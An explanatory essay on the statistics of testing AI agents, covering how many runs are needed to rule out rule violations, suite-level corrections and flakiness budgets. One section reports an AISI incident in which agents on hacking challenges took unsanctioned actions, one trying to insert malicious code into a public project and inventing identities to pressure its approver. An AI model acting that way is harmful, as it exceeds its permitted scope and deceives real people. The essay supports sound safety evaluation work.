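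The success rate doubled from three in ten to six in ten, but ten attempts give very wide intervals. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between 11% and 60%, and six in ten with a rate between 31% and 83%. More than half of each interval overlaps the other.

Overlap alone doesn't prove there is no difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test starts by assuming that the two checkpoints are equally good. If chance alone had divided the nine successes between two groups of ten attempts, the groups would differ by three or more successes 37% of the time. The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

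AISI also had evidence from a second scenario, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had never finished. AISI also counts the steps a model completes, which is more informative than a pass or fail. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so a tester could compare averages even if neither model ever finished. The improvement may well be real, but the two success counts for The Last Ones don't establish it.

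The counts establish that the model can finish the attack, because one success is enough for that. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model can't. AISI had given four earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, five attempts each at the full budget of 100 million tokens, and none finished. Five failures rule out only success rates above 45%. AISI also expects models to do better with a larger budget, so "could not finish" applies only to five attempts at 100 million tokens each.

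### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

AISI's second case is closer to the folder test because it concerns conduct that a tester did not want. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

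Ten in 122 is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. If every run had an 8.2% chance of an unsanctioned action, AISI's usual ten attempts would all be free of one 42.5% of the time. A tester would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

But the 122 runs included seven models and two simulated networks, so 8.2% isn't the rate for any one of them. AISI reports 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes all the unsanctioned actions to these two models. It says GPT-5.6 Sol's came from a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were Mythos 5's.

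| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Chance that ten runs are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 75% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 42.5% |

Ten runs would probably have revealed the behavior in Mythos 5, but probably not in GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero in the third row is weak evidence about each of the five models. If each model had about nine runs (AISI doesn't say), nine clean runs would rule out only rates above 28%.

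The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The interval therefore understates the true uncertainty.

Some runs had an error in the instructions that led the agent to believe it had to go outside its intended scope to solve the task. A tester who wants the rate of unsanctioned actions on the intended task has to leave out every run with that error, including those in which the agent took none. AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions, so the error doesn't explain all of them.

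AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings. That is reasonable, because its data show that the behavior can happen but give only a rough idea of how often.

### When one run is enough

One run is enough to show that an agent can do something, as long as the tester has confirmed the judge's label.

A single failure can also settle a verdict if the threshold is very strict. An agent with a 99.9% pass rate fails its first run only once in 1,000 tests, so a failure on the first run is strong evidence that the agent doesn't meet a 99.9% threshold. This works only if the failure comes in the first few runs, because one failure in 1,000 runs is consistent with that threshold.

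A single run can reveal gross errors, such as a setup program that no longer works or a change to the instructions that makes the agent leave its folder every time. One run is also enough for any deterministic part of the test, such as the program that searches a saved log for forbidden paths.

### The objection of cost

Repeated runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj considers a suite of 50 test cases, each run 100 times, at $5 to $15 per complex run with a leading model. Checking the suite once would cost $25,000 to $75,000, and teams may change their code several times a day. t0yv0 concludes that precise answers are sometimes impractical and that teams have to accept some uncertainty.

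The cost of a run varies widely, though. Bhardwaj's 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each. At that price, 59 runs of the folder test cost less than $2. At $15 per run, they cost $885, which is a lot to spend on every code change but not on a release. A company that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day pays for 59 runs every 85 minutes in ordinary use.

Sequential testing and stopping at the first violation also reduce the amount of testing needed for agents that are clearly good or clearly bad. If most of a run consists of harmless preparation, the team can save the agent's state just before it decides whether to open the settings file and start many short runs from there. These runs measure how often the agent leaves its folder from that point, so the team needs several saved states that represent the different ways the agent gets there.

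For very rare failures, Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, and sample from the altered model. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each appearance counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer, and 10% of 0.001 is 1 in 10,000, the original model's rate.

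Angell and colleagues' method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and it could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internal activations and token probabilities, which customers of a hosted model don't usually have. Angell and colleagues tested it on answers to single requests, and it would be harder to apply to an agent whose actions change the files it sees next.

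Whatever method a team uses, it still needs to say how much its test has ruled out. If it can do only ten runs and all are clean, it can report that they rule out violation rates above 26%, but it shouldn't report that the agent stays inside its folder.

It may also be a mistake to spend the whole budget on one scenario. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Milletarì and Kundu note that repeating the same tasks can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. After several hundred runs of the folder test, the team will know the violation rate for one script and one settings file quite precisely, and it may learn more by changing the files for the next run.

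## Verdicts on a whole test suite

Suppose the team writes 50 versions of the folder test, with different scripts, neighboring files and instructions. Each version is a test case with its own pass rate, and the team needs one verdict on all of them. A rule that rarely gives the wrong verdict on one test case can give the wrong verdict on a suite of 50 most of the time.

### How false alarms add up

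In continuous integration, one failing test is usually enough to turn the whole suite red. If each of m independent test cases raises a false alarm with probability a, the chance of at least one false alarm in the suite is

1 − (1 − a)^m.

The rule that accepts at most one violation in 20 runs fails an agent with a 99% pass rate only 1.7% of the time. If the agent has that pass rate on each of the 50 test cases, the suite will fail 57% of the time.

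t0yv0 works backward from a suite that engineers could live with, one that has a 90% chance of raising no false alarm. Each test may then fail by chance with probability 1 − 0.9^(1/m).

| Tests in the suite | Highest acceptable chance failure rate per test |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.66% |
| 64 | 0.16% |
| 256 | 0.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.01% |

Showing that one test fails no more than 0.01% of the time takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, so checking all 1,024 tests would take about 30 million. t0yv0 advises teams to put off large suites for as long as they can by splitting a system into smaller prompts, each with a few tests.

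Missed failures don't add up this way. If the agent is bad on one test case, the suite can pass only if that case passes, so adding good cases doesn't make the bad one easier to miss.

Inconclusive verdicts add up across a suite. In Bhardwaj's framework, a suite fails if any test case fails, passes only if all of them pass, and is otherwise inconclusive. With an 85% threshold and 200 runs per case, the folder agent passes a single test case 56% of the time, but it passes all ten cases in a suite of similar ones only 0.3% of the time. A 90% chance of passing all ten takes about 775 runs per case, compared with 470 for a single case.

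### The Holm correction

Bhardwaj recommends the Holm correction, which uses the test cases' p-values to limit the chance of any false alarm in the suite to a chosen level, usually 5%. A test case's p-value here is the chance that an agent exactly at the threshold would have at least as many violations as the tester saw.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, up to 5% for the largest.
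3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. The test cases before it fail, and the others don't.

The table applies this to four test cases with 20 runs each and a threshold of 95%.

| Violations in 20 runs | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.03% | 1.25% | fail |
| 4 | 1.59% | 1.67% | fail |
| 3 | 7.5% | 2.5% | stop, no failure |
| 1 | 64% | 5% | not compared |

The older Bonferroni correction applies the strictest limit, 1.25%, to every test case and would have failed only the first. Bhardwaj's one-sentence description of Holm's method leaves out the stopping rule. Without that rule, if two cases had p-values of 3% and 4%, the 4% case would fail and the 3% case would not, even though the evidence against the 3% case is stronger.

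The correction makes real failures harder to detect. With 50 test cases, the first limit is 0.1%, so a case needs at least six violations in 20 runs to fail. The folder agent would fail only 1.1% of the time. Without the correction, four violations would be enough, and the agent would fail 13% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching an agent that passes 90% of its runs, the team needs about 290 runs per test case without the correction and about 545 with it. The corrected total is roughly 27,000 runs for the suite.

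A team can use fewer runs by running a small batch first to decide which cases to run more. It runs each test case 20 times, then runs every case with a violation another 290 times. If the agent has a 99% pass rate on 49 cases and 90% on one, this takes about 3,800 runs on average and catches the bad case about 83% of the time. This differs from rerun on failure because the team fixes the size of the second batch in advance, counts every run in it and reports the violations from the first batch.

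### Failing on any failure or reporting a rate

The team can fail the suite when the total number of failures reaches a limit, instead of on any single failure. t0yv0 recommends summing many trials into a score because this reduces the variance. The table compares the two rules for a suite of 100 test cases, each run once, with the limit set at five failures.

| State of the agent | Red if any run fails | Red if five or more fail |
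|---|---|---|
| 99% pass rate on every case | 63% | 0.3% |
| 99% on 99 cases, 0% on one | 100% | 1.8% |
| 95% on every case | 99.4% | 56% |
| 90% on every case | almost 100% | 98% |

The total is much better at distinguishing a healthy agent from one that has become worse everywhere. But it almost never detects a test case that has broken completely, because a single case that always fails changes the average by only one point. If the broken case is the one with a password file next to the script, the team will release an agent that opens the file every time.

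A suite can use both rules, with a limit on the total and a minimum pass rate for each test case that matters by itself. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly reports task success, rule compliance, consistency and several other metrics separately instead of combining them into one score, and advises setting a minimum for acceptable results before the runs begin. A high success rate then can't make up for poor rule compliance.

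### Variation between prompts and between runs

An average over a suite has two sources of error. The agent finds some prompts harder than others, so the average depends on which prompts the team happened to choose. The agent's behavior on each prompt also varies from run to run. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average for m prompts with n runs each as

B/m + W/(m × n),

and credit the formula to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. B is the variance of the true pass rates across prompts, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run. More runs per prompt shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both.

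Suppose B is 0.04 and W is 0.10, which fits a suite with an average pass rate of about 83%, and the team can do 500 runs. The last column gives the violation rates that could be ruled out at 95% confidence if every run on a prompt were clean.

| Design | Standard error of the average | Ruled out if every run of one prompt is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, 1 run each | 1.7 points | above 95% |
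| 100 prompts, 5 runs each | 2.4 points | above 45% |
| 20 prompts, 25 runs each | 4.7 points | above 11% |

With 100 prompts, even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 2.0 points, which is larger than the error from running 500 prompts once each. So a team that wants to know how often the agent breaks the rule across its work should use its runs on new prompts. But running each prompt once gives almost no information about any particular prompt, so a team that wants a verdict on each one has to repeat the runs.

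The first term matters only if the team wants to generalize beyond its own prompts. If the team only wants the average on these 100 prompts, it can make the error as small as it likes by adding runs, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. The formula also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the agent's work, which a handwritten suite seldom is.

Treating repeated runs as separate prompts makes the result look too precise. For the 100 prompts with five runs each, this mistake gives a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 2.4. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, about 2.9 times the mistaken one of 2.5. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites Miller's finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one.

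Engineers at the job-search company Indeed (2026) recommend a method that avoids the mistake without a formula. A computer draws prompts at random from the suite, with replacement, keeps all the runs of each prompt it draws, and recalculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. In a simulation with 200 prompts and five runs of each, 95.2% of these intervals contained the true accuracy of 70%.

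Indeed also tried reducing the five runs of each input to their most common answer. None of the resulting intervals contained the true accuracy, because the most common of several answers is right more often than a single answer. For example, with two possible answers and 70% accuracy, the majority of three is right 78% of the time. A team that takes a majority vote over runs is therefore measuring the accuracy of a product that also takes a majority vote.

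Indeed suggests three or five runs per input for estimating the average, because further runs soon add little. The best number also depends on the cost of a new prompt. If writing and checking one costs as much as ten runs, the cheapest design has √(10 × W/B) runs per prompt, which is five in the example. Five runs are far too few for a verdict on a single test case.

### Rewording the same request

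A prompt's wording is another source of variation. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three question-answering benchmarks, varying details that shouldn't affect the meaning, such as how the instructions are phrased or how the answer options are labeled. Scores varied with the wording on all three benchmarks. The models' ranges often overlapped so much that no model was clearly best, and the choice of wording could have determined the ranking.

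They also propose a way to decide how many wordings to test:

1. Run a cheap model on 100 randomly chosen wordings and treat its average and variance as the true values.
2. Draw many smaller sets from the 100 and measure how far each set's average and variance are from those values.
3. Choose the smallest set size for which the error is almost always at most 0.01. (They ask for a probability of at least 90%.)

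The number of wordings needed differed between benchmarks and models. In tests by Lior and colleagues, a small Llama model needed at least as many as a much larger one, so a small model may give a safe estimate for a larger one. But the sets were drawn from the same 100 wordings used to calculate the true values, so the error must reach zero at 100 even if 100 wordings are too few. Lior and colleagues also say they did not directly study how benchmark size or sampling settings affect the number needed.

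A team can test several wordings of each prompt without adding runs. Suppose differences in wording add a variance of 0.02 to the earlier example. Running each of 100 prompts five times in one wording gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Running each prompt once in each of five wordings reduces the error to 2.5 points, and the result no longer depends on a single wording.

A test case's pass rate is then an average over wordings, which can hide one wording that makes the agent leave its folder every time. If all the violations come from one wording, the team should make that wording a separate test case and run it many times.

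### Comparing two versions

A team that changes its agent often wants to know only whether the new version is worse. Bhardwaj's formula for the number of runs each version needs is

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (p_old − p_new)².

For a drop in pass rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a missed failure, this gives (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 215 runs per version. Testing against a fixed threshold took about 101 runs for the same two pass rates. The last column uses the strictest Holm limit for a suite of 50 test cases.

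| Fall in pass rate | Runs per version, one test case | Runs per version, 50 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 19 | 41 |
| 90% to 80% | 215 | 480 |
| 90% to 85% | 750 | 1,660 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,530 | 5,640 |

The last row is the hardest to afford, although a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of violations.

Bhardwaj's own verdict rule would miss many of these failures. It reports a regression only if the measured fall is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum that the team sets. This stops very large tests from failing a version over a trivial difference. But if the minimum and the true fall are both ten points, the measured fall will be smaller than ten about half the time, so the rule will detect the regression in about half of all tests, not in the 90% that Bhardwaj claims. Setting the minimum at five points restores the 90%.

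The team can save half the runs by comparing the new version with stored results from the old one, if it runs the model itself. The provider of a hosted model may have updated it since those results were stored, as in Bhardwaj's example of the agent that worked on Monday and failed on Wednesday. The team would then attribute the effect of the update to its own change. Running both versions on the same day avoids this.

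Comparing suite averages takes fewer runs, especially if both versions get the same prompts. In the example with 100 prompts and five runs each, the difference between the versions has a standard error of 3.5 points if they get different prompts. If they get the same prompts and the change affects every prompt equally, the standard error is 2.0 points, because differences in prompt difficulty cancel out.

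But an average can rise while the agent gets worse at particular tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on the 507 tasks of the Thinkingbox benchmark. The average pass rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five business areas, but the measured pass rate fell on 126 tasks, a quarter of the total. Some of those falls are due to chance. They found 164 tasks where the 95% interval for the change, up or down, excluded zero, compared with about 25 expected if the training had changed nothing. They don't report how many of the 164 were falls, which a team would need to know before replacing the old version.

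Leaderboards have the same problem across many models. *evalci* re-analyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Testing the log instead of the verdict

Since pass/fail results need so many runs, Bhardwaj proposes getting more information from each run. The AgentAssay framework turns the log of a run into a list of numbers, which Bhardwaj calls a behavioral fingerprint. The numbers include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, whether it hit an error and how long its output was. A statistical test (Hotelling's T²) then checks whether the average fingerprints of two sets of runs differ.

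Bhardwaj tried this in 7,605 runs with five models and three kinds of agent, for online shopping, customer support and coding. Part of the experiment compared several testing methods on four of the models. In the table, "detection" is the share of comparisons in which a method reported a change.

| Method | Average new runs | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
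| Pass/fail, sequential test | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored logs | 0 | 94% |

Every model passed every run, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect, and the 0% that Bhardwaj presents as a failure of pass/fail testing was the correct result. The experiment shows that fingerprints can detect differences in behavior, but not that they find regressions. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

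The perfect pass rate also explains why the sequential test saved 78% of the runs. Because no run failed, the test stopped after 22 runs every time, and an agent with some violations would have needed more. The 100% saving in the last row doesn't apply to a new version of an agent because, according to Bhardwaj's own analysis, finding a regression requires new runs of that version.

The report's figures are also inconsistent. The detection rate with fingerprints is 86% in one place and 79% or 80% in others, and the rate for the full system is 94% or 98%. It has a single author, who also wrote the software, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment.

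Fingerprints may still be useful for the folder test. If a new version starts listing the parent folder in most runs, this will be visible in the log long before the 215 runs needed to detect a rise in violations. But the fingerprint also changes when a new version finishes the repair in fewer steps, so a change is a poor reason to fail a test case, though a good reason to run it more often.

### Flakiness budgets

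A flakiness budget is a failure rate that a team agrees to tolerate. For example, a team might run each test 10 to 50 times and require an 80% pass rate on a task that the agent should complete 90% of the time, but require every run to pass on safety-critical tasks.

Setting the requirement below the expected rate is sensible because it allows for chance variation. The table shows how often an agent meets the 80% requirement.

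| True pass rate | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 80% | 68% | 58% |
| 70% | 38% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | almost 0 |

For a single test case, 50 runs work well, but with only 10, an agent whose pass rate has fallen from 90% to 70% still passes the test 38% of the time. For a suite of 50 test cases, even 50 runs per case aren't enough. If the agent has the expected 90% pass rate on every case, the chance that at least one case fails is 37% with 50 runs per case and 97% with 10.

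Suppose the team instead accepts any pass rate from 85% to 95%. If 45 of 50 runs pass, the 95% confidence interval runs from 78.6% to 95.7%, wider than the accepted range. Telling a 95% agent from an 85% agent, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, takes about 90 runs. Telling an 85% agent from an 80% agent with the same error rates takes about 620. With 10 to 50 runs, the team can catch an agent whose pass rate has collapsed, but can't tell whether a working agent is inside the range.

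The range may also be too wide. An agent that falls from 95% to 85% has three times as many violations but stays within its budget. That may be tolerable if the violations are badly formatted reports, but not if the agent is opening other people's files.

The stricter rule for safety-critical tasks suits the folder test better, and it makes the number of runs matter even more. The folder agent has a 35% chance of completing 10 runs without a violation and a 0.5% chance of completing 50. Fifty clean runs rule out violation rates above 5.8%, so an agent that passes could still leave its folder in one run out of twenty. In a suite of 50 such test cases, each run 50 times, an agent that breaks the rule once in 1,000 runs will have at least one violation 92% of the time. The team then has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, which more runs cannot settle.
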